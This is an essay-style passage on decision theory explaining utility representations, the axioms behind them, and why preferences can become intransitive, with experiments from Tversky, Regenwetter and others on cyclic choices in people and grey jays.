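# Non-transitive preferences and coherent agency in artificial agents

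## What does it mean for preferences to have a utility representation, or to lack one?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options. Most of it describes an agent by its preferences, which are comparisons between pairs of options, and then replaces the comparisons with numbers called utilities, so that the agent ranks one option above another exactly when the first has the higher number. The replacement does not always work. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or in symbols A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. A utility function u for this agent would have to satisfy

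u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible, since no number is greater than itself. Such preferences are non-transitive, and a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start is a preference cycle.

Many economists and philosophers regard an agent with a preference cycle as irrational, chiefly because a trader could apparently lead it through a series of trades back to where it started, charging it for each one. Philosophers call this a money pump. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since used the argument to predict that very capable systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. Judging either claim requires knowing what a utility function is and the different ways an agent can lack one.

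An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when it finds A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain the relation through an imaginary questionnaire in which the agent says, for every pair of options, whether it prefers the first, prefers the second, or regards them as equally desirable. They assume that the agent answers every question. This is a substantive assumption, because it may be that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, in which case the agent has a preferential gap between A and B. Completeness is the axiom that there are no such gaps.

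Transitivity is the axiom that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It applies to indifference as well as strict preference. Acyclicity is a weaker condition that forbids only cycles of strict preference. For example, an agent with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C violates transitivity but satisfies acyclicity, because its strict preferences don't form a cycle.

### Utility as a ranking

A utility representation gives each option x a number u(x) such that x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). With finitely many options, such numbers exist if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

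Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c then a ≥ c. Preferences that can be represented by numbers must therefore also be complete and transitive. To prove the converse, Osborne and Rubinstein construct the numbers from the bottom up. They assign 1 to the worst options, meaning those that every option in the set is at least as good as, and remove them. They then assign 2 to the worst of the remaining options, and continue until none are left. The agent is indifferent between options removed at the same stage and strictly prefers an option removed later to one removed earlier.

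The procedure needs a worst option at every stage, and completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is one. Let x be the worst option in some set, and add a new option y. By completeness, either y ≽ x or x ≻ y. If y ≽ x, then x is still the worst. If x ≻ y, then y is now the worst, because every other option in the set was at least as good as x and so, by transitivity, is at least as good as y. Adding options one at a time therefore always leaves a set with a worst option. The cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A has no worst option, because the agent strictly prefers each of the three to one of the others.

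Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. If r is the row, counted from the screen, and c is the column, counted from the left, then u = 50r − c + 1 represents her preferences. It assigns 1 to the right-hand end of the front row and 2,000 to the left-hand end of the back row. Only the order of these numbers is meaningful. Any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good utility function, so a number twice as high doesn't mean that the customer likes the seat twice as much.

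Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, credits Georg Cantor with the proof that the same equivalence extends beyond finite sets to all countable sets, whose members can be written in a list, even an endless one. It can fail for uncountable sets. The standard counterexample, which Osborne and Rubinstein take from Gérard Debreu, concerns pairs (x₁, x₂) of real numbers between 0 and 1. The agent always prefers the pair with the larger first number and looks at the second only to break ties. For each value of x, this agent strictly prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so a utility function u would have to leave an interval between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). The intervals for different values of x cannot overlap, and each contains a rational number (a fraction). There would then be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1, and Cantor showed that there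 are too few fractions for that. Yet this agent can compare every pair of options and its preferences are transitive, so the lack of a utility function is not by itself a sign of confusion.

### What risk adds

Most choices have uncertain results. Decision theorists model them as lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write pL + (1−p)N for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their work on game theory in the 1940s, showed what preferences over lotteries must be like for the agent to count as maximising an average. In a common modern form there are four axioms:

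- Completeness: for all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N. A small enough risk of N does not spoil L, and a small enough chance of L does not redeem N.

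Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility as the second. A lottery's expected utility is the sum p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ.

*Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, sketches a proof that constructs the utilities, although it divides the assumptions into six axioms instead of four. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and getting the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For example, if A is best, C is worst, and the agent finds B exactly as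 good as a 70 per cent chance of A with C otherwise, then u(B) = 0.7. Replacing B with this equivalent turns a coin toss between B and C into a 35 per cent chance of A and a 65 per cent chance of C. The coin toss therefore has utility 0.35, which is the average of u(B) and u(C). Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of A with C otherwise, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of A.

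These utilities contain more information than a ranking. One can still multiply them all by a positive number or add a constant, but no other change will keep the averages right. Differences between utilities can therefore be compared. With the numbers above, the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, meaning that it weighs more when the agent takes risks. Utility need not be proportional to money. Most people would rather have a million dollars than toss a coin for two million or nothing, which the theorem allows if the utility of one million is more than halfway from that of nothing to that of two million. The axioms don't limit what the agent may value or how steeply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that this utility is also not the quantity of pleasure that earlier economists had in mind. The theorist starts with the preferences and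 constructs the function to fit them.

### Indifference that does not carry over

A cycle is the most obvious way for preferences to lack a utility function, but a rather extreme one. The psychologist Luce drew attention to a milder one in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Standard theory treats indifference as transitive, which assumes that people can discriminate perfectly between utilities, and they cannot. In his example, as Suzuki reports it, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. They cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last. A utility function would have to assign neighbouring cups equal numbers, so all 401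 cups would have the same number, and the function could not represent the strict preference for the first cup over the last.

A utility function with a threshold can represent intransitive indifference. Each cup x gets a number u(x), and the drinker strictly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ, because the drinker notices only differences larger than δ. If the numbers run 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −400, and δ is 50, the drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart but strictly prefers the first to the last. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, on a finite set, such a representation exists if and only if strict preference is what Luce called a semiorder. A semiorder meets three conditions. First, the agent never strictly prefers an option to itself. Second, if w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for any option z either w ≻ z or z ≻ y, because w and y are more than 2δ apart and z can't be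 within δ of both. Third, if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x, because whichever of w and y has the higher utility must also exceed the option below the other by more than δ. The agent's strict preferences are therefore transitive, but its indifference need not be.

Besides poor discrimination, the way options are described can cause violations of transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages, two at a time, in 36 questions. Of roughly 1,300 responses by April 2018, only 15 per cent contained no violation of transitivity, and the median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible trios. A quarter of respondents violated it on a trio that included the same weekend in Paris twice, with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone rated those two packages as equal, yet the order affected how each compared with the third. The questionnaire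 was deliberately long and tiring, so the figures do not measure how people usually choose, but they do show that a change as small as reordering a list can produce a violation.

### Preferential gaps

An agent may also lack a utility function because it does not compare some options at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Some of these gaps exist only because the person has not finished thinking, and more information or reflection would resolve them in a particular way. Others could be resolved in several ways, and some may never be resolved because the person has no common basis for weighing the advantages on each side. In every case, a single utility function implies a comparison the person has not made, since any two numbers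 are either equal or one is larger.

A gap in an agent's preferences is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between A and B, and strictly prefers A⁺, a slightly improved version of A, to A. Then A⁺ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A⁺ ≽ B. If B ≽ A⁺ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A⁺, contradicting the strict preference for A⁺ over A. So the agent must strictly prefer A⁺ to B, however small the improvement. If it has no strict preference between A⁺ and B, it was not indifferent between A and B.

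A parent who follows her children's unanimous opinion, an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, fits this pattern. She weakly prefers one holiday to another only if every child does, so her preferences are transitive but incomplete when the children disagree. Suppose two children rate holiday A at 5 and 1, holiday B at 1 and 5, and an improved A⁺ at 5 and 2. The parent strictly prefers A⁺ to A, but she can't rank either against B because the children disagree about both comparisons.

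The test depends on transitivity, as the sugar example shows. If B is better than A by less than the drinker can taste, an improvement that is just noticeable against A may be too small to notice against B, so the result looks like a gap. A larger improvement distinguishes a real gap from an apparent one. If the drinker's threshold is fixed, improving A by more than twice that threshold will make the drinker prefer A⁺ to B, whereas the parent's gap remains however much the first child comes to like A⁺, as long as the second child still prefers B.

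Preferences with gaps can still have a good deal of mathematical structure. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a counterpart to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory for agents that do not compare every pair of options. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, a utility function of this kind assigns A the higher utility, but a higher utility does not imply a preference. Under fairly wide conditions, the whole family of such functions determines the preferences even though no single member does. The parent's preferences, for example, can be represented by a separate utility function for each child, with the parent preferring one option to another when it has higher utility on every function.

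### Failures that appear only under risk

Some agents have complete and transitive preferences but do not maximise expected utility. For example, an agent might rank every gamble it meets, with A ≻ B ≻ C, and refuse to trade B for any gamble on A that carries a risk of C, however small the risk. This violates continuity. No assignment of utilities can explain the refusal, because the expected utility of a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise approaches u(A) as p approaches 1, and so exceeds u(B) when p is high enough.

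Independence fails in a well-known pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 and *Preferences and Utility* reproduces. The first choice is between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the 10 per cent chance in the second. Let u₀, u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of nothing, one million and 2.5 million. Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides of the first comparison leaves

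0.11u₁ > 0.10u₂ + 0.01u₀.

Subtracting 0.89u₀ from both sides of the second inequality leaves the same inequality with its direction reversed, so no utilities satisfy both. People with these preferences can still have complete and transitive preferences overall. However, they give extra weight to certainty, which a probability-weighted average of utilities can't represent.

### What acyclic preferences keep

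Preferences can lack a utility function in many ways, but cycles also rule out a weaker representation, in which the numbers only have to rise with every strict preference. On a finite set, any agent whose strict preferences are acyclic has a representation of this weaker kind, even if its preferences violate completeness, transitivity or both. The construction resembles the earlier one. At least one option is not strictly preferred to any other, because otherwise one could keep stepping from each option to another that it beats, and in a finite set the steps would eventually return to an option already visited, which would make a cycle. This option gets the number 1 and is removed, an option chosen the same way from those left gets 2, and so on. Whenever x ≻ y, y must be removed before x, so x gets the higher number. If the preferences contain a cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the numbers would have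 to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, proves a slightly stronger version, in which a weakly preferred option must also never have a lower number than the alternative. Such numbers exist exactly when no loop of weak preferences contains a strict one. The parent's preferences meet this condition, but the coffee drinker's don't, because the row of cups forms a loop of indifferences with one strict preference in it. With the cups numbered from 0 down to −400, though, the cup the drinker strictly prefers still always has the higher number.

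Dean also notes that the one-way version, unlike a full utility function, does not let us work out the agent's preferences from the numbers. If we add up the two children's ratings, A and B each score 6 and A⁺ scores 7, but the parent does not prefer A⁺ to B. The numbers are still useful in practice, because an agent that always takes the available option with the highest number will never pass over an option it strictly prefers to the one it took. By contrast, an agent choosing among all three options in a cycle will pass over one it strictly prefers, whichever it picks. Numerical descriptions of cyclic preferences exist, but they assign numbers to pairs of options rather than to individual options.

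### Choosing, judging and acting "as if"

So far a preference could be either a disposition to choose, meaning that the agent would take A if it had to pick between A and B, or a judgement or motive that helps explain the choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the psychological notion and defining preference through choice. Osborne and Rubinstein, by contrast, treat preferences as mental attitudes that people have even toward things they could never choose, such as the weather. Critics of Samuelson's approach add that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Dean points out that the bottle he buys in a large wine shop is almost certainly not his favourite there, since he has not looked at every bottle.

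Which axiom an agent has broken can depend on whether preference is read as a disposition to choose or as a judgement. *Preferences and Utility* defends completeness on the ground that an agent must act, and that by acting it prefers one outcome to the other, at least implicitly. This is close to a truism if preference is a disposition to choose, but if it is a judgement, an agent can pick an option without having ranked it. Suppose an agent always chooses A⁺ over A but will choose either way between B and each of them. On the judgement reading, its preferences may well be incomplete. Someone who infers indifference whenever the agent would choose either way must conclude from the same behaviour that its preferences are complete and its indifference is not transitive.

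The dispositional reading also makes preference cycles harder to establish. Suppose someone takes A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. Dean observes that if indifference is allowed, any set of single choices fits a utility function, because the agent might be indifferent among all the options, which would make every choice one of the best. To show a cycle of strict preferences, we need evidence that the agent isn't indifferent, such as that it makes the same choices repeatedly or will give something up to switch.

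Whether machines have preferences in the judgement sense is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that only creatures with states of mind truly have preferences, and grant only that a machine may behave in a way that fits a preference relation. Functionalists identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour and see no reason to exclude machines. A utility representation is available on either view because it makes no claim about internal machinery. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, it means that the decision maker chooses "as if" trying to pick a best available element. The customer in the cinema walks to the back and turns left without computing 50r − c + 1, and a robot that found its seat by the same rule would not need to store the formula.

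## Why might an agent's preferences run in a circle?

An agent's preferences can form a cycle over three options even when the rule it follows looks sensible for every pair. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) describes examples of cycles in law, biology and economics, and identifies two common conditions that produce them: the agent judges by several criteria, or it cannot tell similar options apart. Economists and philosophers have also proposed that cycles can arise from regret, or because an option's value depends on what it is compared with.

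The options in the table below can form one preference cycle when an agent compares them on several criteria and another when it takes regret into account. Each option has three numbers, and higher numbers are better.

| Option | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

### Several criteria and a majority vote

Suppose the columns are criteria and the agent prefers whichever of two options scores higher on most of them. Y beats X on criteria 1 and 2, X beats Z on 2 and 3, and Z beats Y on 1 and 3. The agent's preferences are therefore X ≻ Z ≻ Y ≻ X, although each criterion alone ranks the three options without a cycle.

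The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785 for voters. If each column contains one voter's ratings, one majority prefers X to Z, another prefers Z to Y, and a third prefers Y to X, even though each voter's ranking is transitive. The same can happen to any agent that settles disagreements among its parts by majority vote, such as a company with a board of three.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for cycles in individual people's preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, and did not let them answer that they were indifferent. From highest to lowest, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in beauty, and z, x, y in wealth. Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each time taking the partner who was better in two of the three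 respects. If the students had chosen at random, about one in eight, or 8 students, would have produced this cycle, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation. May took such results to suggest that utility theory cannot describe many people's preferences even approximately.

The usual reply is that majority rule counts how many criteria favour an option but ignores by how much. In the table, every option scores 6 in total, so an agent that added up the scores would be indifferent among all three. Any agent that gives each option its own total and then compares the totals has transitive preferences, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. But adding the scores requires a common scale for trading beauty against wealth, and the agent may not have one.

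Changing the voting rule does not help much. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, applies to criteria as well as voters. It covers any rule that compares two options only by how each criterion ranks them, follows the criteria when they all agree, and does not let a single criterion settle every comparison. With three or more options, any such rule fails to give a complete and transitive overall ranking for some rankings by the criteria. The parent who followed only her children's unanimous opinion avoided cycles by accepting preferential gaps. If she had counted the votes of three children instead, she would have closed the gaps but risked cycles.

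### Regret

Now read the columns as three equally likely states of the world, such as three kinds of weather, and the numbers as the utility of what the agent receives in each. All three options have an expected utility of 2, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent among them. In *Regret Theory* (1982), the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed instead that people feel regret when they learn that another option would have turned out better, and that they will give up some expected gain to avoid that regret. David Bell developed a similar idea the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*.

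An agent that takes X rather than Y gets 1 less than it could have had in each of states 1 and 2. If it takes Y instead, it gets 2 less in state 3. If it regrets these shortfalls, and one regret of size 2 outweighs two of size 1, it prefers X to Y. It likewise prefers Y to Z, because Z risks a regret of 2 in state 2, and Z to X, because X risks a regret of 2 in state 1. So X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X.

In symbols, the agent prefers x to y when

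p₁Q(x₁ − y₁) + p₂Q(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i, Q(d) is the weight of a difference d, and Q(−d) = −Q(d). For X against Y, the sum is ⅓[Q(2) − 2Q(1)], and the comparisons of Y with Z and of Z with X give the same result. If Q is proportional to the difference, the sum is zero, as in expected-utility theory. If Q(2) is more than twice Q(1), the regret cycle appears. If Q(2) is less than twice Q(1), the cycle runs the other way, and majority voting is the extreme case, in which a difference counts the same whatever its size.

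The psychologist Amos Tversky had already proved a general result of this kind. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, considers an agent that compares two options attribute by attribute, weighs each difference by some continuous increasing function, and adds up the results. With three or more attributes, such an agent is sure to be transitive only if every one of these functions is linear. When the same function φ applies to every attribute, the table already contains the main idea. Choose any positive a and b, and three options such that

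- X minus Y is (−a, −b, a+b),
- Y minus Z is (−b, a+b, −a),
- Z minus X is (a+b, −a, −b).

Each column sums to zero because the comparisons return to the start. Each row gives φ(a+b) − φ(a) − φ(b). If this is positive, X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X, and if it is negative, the cycle is reversed. To avoid cycles altogether, the agent needs φ(a+b) = φ(a) + φ(b) for every a and b, which means that an increasing φ must be linear. This condition is very restrictive, but people have good reasons to compare options attribute by attribute. Tversky points out that it is much easier to judge how two candidates differ in intelligence than to combine one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability into a total.

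Some critics of regret theory reply that getting 1 when one could have had 3 is a different outcome from getting 1 when one could have had 2, so describing the options more finely would remove the cycle. Other critics doubt that people have the predicted preferences. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured how strongly each participant responded to regret and to similarity between options, then designed choices that should have produced cycles for that person, but observed only a few. *Risky decision making* (2016) likewise reports that the cycles regret theory predicts did not appear in earlier tests, including one designed so that a general model containing regret theory implied that some must occur. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo suspect that the theory is wrong to treat each state separately, which prevents an option's payoff in one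 state from affecting how much its payoff in another matters.

Regret theory also needed an account of choices among more than two actions, since cyclic pairwise preferences don't determine which action to take. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden gave an account in which a person with such preferences does not go round the cycle forever.

### Differences too small to notice

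The coffee drinker who could not taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar had intransitive indifference but no cycle of strict preferences. Adding a second attribute that the drinker can always perceive, such as a small payment for each sweeter cup, breaks the ties between neighbouring cups and may turn the loop of indifference into a strict cycle. Tversky designed an experiment around this idea, using five gambles:

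| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble paid out if a spinner stopped on the black sector of a disc. Participants saw the payoff as a number but had to judge the probability from the size of the sector. Tversky expected some of them to ignore a difference in probability of 1/24 between adjacent gambles and choose the higher payoff, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But they would choose e over a, because the difference in probability between those two is obvious. Under this kind of rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, the agent decides by the more important attribute if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise by the less important one.

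Tversky began with 18 Harvard students and kept the 8 whose choices in a preliminary session showed signs of the pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. For six of the eight, their more frequent choices formed a cycle, and the result was statistically significant for five by his test. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Another explained that he went by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

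The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles, as the explanation implies. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability. He also found intransitive choices between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He selected 15 of 36 students and built profiles to suit each one's threshold. About 31 per cent of the trios they judged were intransitive, compared with the 20 per cent expected under the best-fitting transitive model.

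Tversky thought that shoppers do the same. A buyer who plans to spend $2,089 on a plain car agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each adds little to the price. The buyer ends up with a car for $2,593 and realises that the extras together are not worth $504. Tversky doubted that this was necessarily irrational. A rule that ignores small differences saves effort and usually gives good results, and he had designed his gambles to make it fail.

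The philosopher Warren Quinn described a more troubling case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never move down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. At 1,000, however, he is in such pain that he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. His preferences therefore form a cycle of 1,001 settings, and he has a clear reason for each preference.

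Some of the man's small steps may be worse than they seem. Two neighbouring settings can feel the same side by side even though only one of them feels different from a third, lower setting. Comparing both with the lower setting would then show that they differ in pain. If the pain of all 1,000 steps together outweighs $10 million, the pain of the average step must outweigh $10,000. This inference assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms of the steps. Those who think the man's preferences are reasonable reject that assumption, because they think a pain he cannot distinguish from the previous one gives him no reason to stop.

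Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), trace the puzzle to the vagueness of the man's goal, a life reasonably free of pain. No single step ruins that goal, much as no single idle afternoon prevents a writer from finishing a book. Each further step is therefore permissible but not required, and the man goes wrong only if he takes so many that he has in effect abandoned the goal. Chrisoula Andreou, in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006), regards his preferences as understandable even though they are intransitive, but thinks he needs a plan to stop at some acceptable setting, because simply following his preferences would lead him to disaster. Quinn recommended choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. The man can use such a plan to decide how to act, but his preferences will still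 run in a circle, because when he reaches the chosen setting he will still prefer the next one.

### Value that depends on the comparison

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that cycles can arise even when the agent notices every difference. In *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), Temkin compares pains of different intensity and duration. Two years of torture seem better than slightly milder torture that lasts several times as long. That seems better than a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than a mosquito bite but lasts throughout an enormously long life. Yet most people would judge a life of that length to be better with the mosquito bite than with two years of torture. If all these judgements are correct, "better than" runs in a circle. Rachels gives similar arguments in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than*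 (1998).

Temkin thinks preferences can run in a circle because different considerations matter in different comparisons. Between two pains of similar intensity, we look mainly at how long they last. Between torture and a mosquito bite, we look at intensity, and the torture is worse however long the bite lasts. Temkin thinks that some values are essentially comparative, meaning that what counts for or against an option depends on the alternative. If an option's value depended only on its own features, we could give each option a fixed value, and ranking options by those values would not produce a cycle.

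Temkin applies the idea to Derek Parfit's puzzle about populations. Everyone in population A is very well off. Population A⁺ contains the same people, equally well off, and a separate group whose lives are worth living but considerably worse. Population B has as many people as A⁺, all at the same level, which is below that of A but above the average in A⁺. It seems that A⁺ is not worse than A, since the extra people harm nobody, and that B is better than A⁺, since it has less inequality and a higher average. But many people also judge A to be better than B, and transitivity would then make A⁺ worse than A. On Temkin's account, the inequality in A⁺ counts against it when it is compared with B but not when it is compared with A, because A⁺ differs from A only by having extra people. Anyone who also thinks that the extra lives make A⁺ better than A has a full cycle.

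The philosopher John Broome argues that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, like "longer than" and other comparatives. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, discusses this defence of transitivity alongside one from Donald Davidson, who held that transitivity is part of what makes something a preference, just as it is part of what makes length measurable. Veit reports two replies by the economist Paul Anand. Anand argued against Broome that the supposed inconsistency depends on assuming that preferences cannot change when other options become available or disappear. He answered Davidson by offering sports teams as a comparison instead of length, since a lower-ranked team may have exactly the players it needs to beat the champions. Veit doubts that there is one true theory of rationality, and thinks transitivity belongs in some models but not others, depending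 on their purpose.

Anand's example of the teams shows that preference might behave like "beats", but not that "better than" does. If Broome is right about what "better" means, at least one of Temkin's judgements about pain must be false, however plausible each of them is. An agent could still have cyclic preferences, since Broome's argument is about the meaning of "better" and not about what agents can prefer.

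In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (2003), Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve suggest where Temkin's argument might fail. Suppose that the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by t/(1+t), where t is its duration in years. The original torture, two years at intensity 100, has a badness of about 67. Six years at intensity 95 is worse, at about 81, and for any pain there is another that is slightly milder but longer and worse. But t/(1+t) is always less than 1, so no pain with an intensity below 67 can be worse than the original torture. A series that gets worse at each step must therefore take smaller and smaller steps in intensity, and it never reaches the mosquito bite. Temkin can reply that a fixed drop in intensity seems too small to make up for a much longer duration anywhere on the scale. To keep transitivity, one has to accept that at some point on the scale the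 drop does make up for the longer duration, however long the milder pain lasts.

### Cycles or changes of mind?

People given the same choice twice sometimes choose differently, so a cycle in their answers may come from a slip or a change of mind. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose published an experiment in which 74 students judged which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and did so again two months later. He counted 341 intransitive patterns the first time and 336 the second. But more than 90 per cent of the patterns from the first round did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together.

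Tversky allowed for such variation by counting x as preferred to y only if the person chose x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities, which he called weak stochastic transitivity. A person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must also choose x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the probability of choosing x over z to be at least as high as each of the other two probabilities.

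Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that a person can violate the weak condition while having transitive preferences at every moment. They imagine an academic who meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. She ranks the possible places ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so her daily rankings combine into a cycle just as voters' rankings do in Condorcet's paradox.

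Their own test asks whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. Write P(x,y) for the probability of choosing x over y. Whenever the person's current ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. The chance that both comparisons hold at once is at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1, so

P(x,z) ≥ P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1.

The academic's choices exactly meet this bound, since ⅔ + ⅔ − 1 = ⅓. Suppose someone else chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent. This violates the inequality, because a mixture of rankings would require at least 80 per cent, but it still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. If there are at most five options and the agent must choose one from each pair, a mixture of strict rankings can produce the choice probabilities if and only if all inequalities of this form hold.

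The test gives a very different result from Tversky's when applied to his gambles. Six of his eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. The student who chose a over e 15 per cent of the time had chosen a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent, so the inequality required at least 30 per cent. In a sample of 20 choices, that is the difference between 3 and 6, which could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and his co-authors add that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's own test used the wrong statistical distribution. With the correct one, only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant.

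This reanalysis shows that changing but transitive rankings could have produced the data, not that they did. One student had described an intransitive rule and followed it closely. A 2005 Bayesian comparison by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky, but it did not include mixtures of rankings.

The new experiment in *Transitivity of Preferences* is stronger evidence. The experimenters did not select the 18 participants for signs of intransitivity, and each participant chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set repeated Tversky's gambles with payoffs adjusted to 2007 prices. In another, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, which made the choices harder. In the last, the prizes were goods such as film rentals or coffees. Of the 54 sets of choices, only 2 violated the inequalities significantly, about as many as a test with a 5 per cent error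 rate would produce by chance. Both came from the same person. Simulations suggested that the test would detect 77 per cent of departures from a mixture of rankings. But Regenwetter and colleagues drew those departures at random, so the figure does not show how often the test would detect the cycle Tversky predicted.

*Transitive Mate Preferences*, a study of choices between potential romantic partners, supports the same conclusion. May had asked for each choice once, whereas participants in this study made the same choices repeatedly, for both short-term and long-term relationships. All four transitive models that the researchers tested described the choices better than four models that allow cycles.

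The best case for cycles in people comes from lotteries like the following. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but if each is drawn independently, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. A person who always prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with random variation. Stable cycles thus seem to be uncommon in ordinary choices between gambles, but they do occur when people follow a rule that produces cycles for the options they are given.

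### Animals and natural selection

The biologist Thomas Waite reported cyclic choices in grey jays, which had to go further into a tube to reach more raisins. When Regenwetter and his co-authors applied their test to his data, 4 of the 12 birds significantly violated the inequalities. That is many more than chance would produce, and a clearer sign of intransitivity than they found in any of the human experiments with many repetitions.

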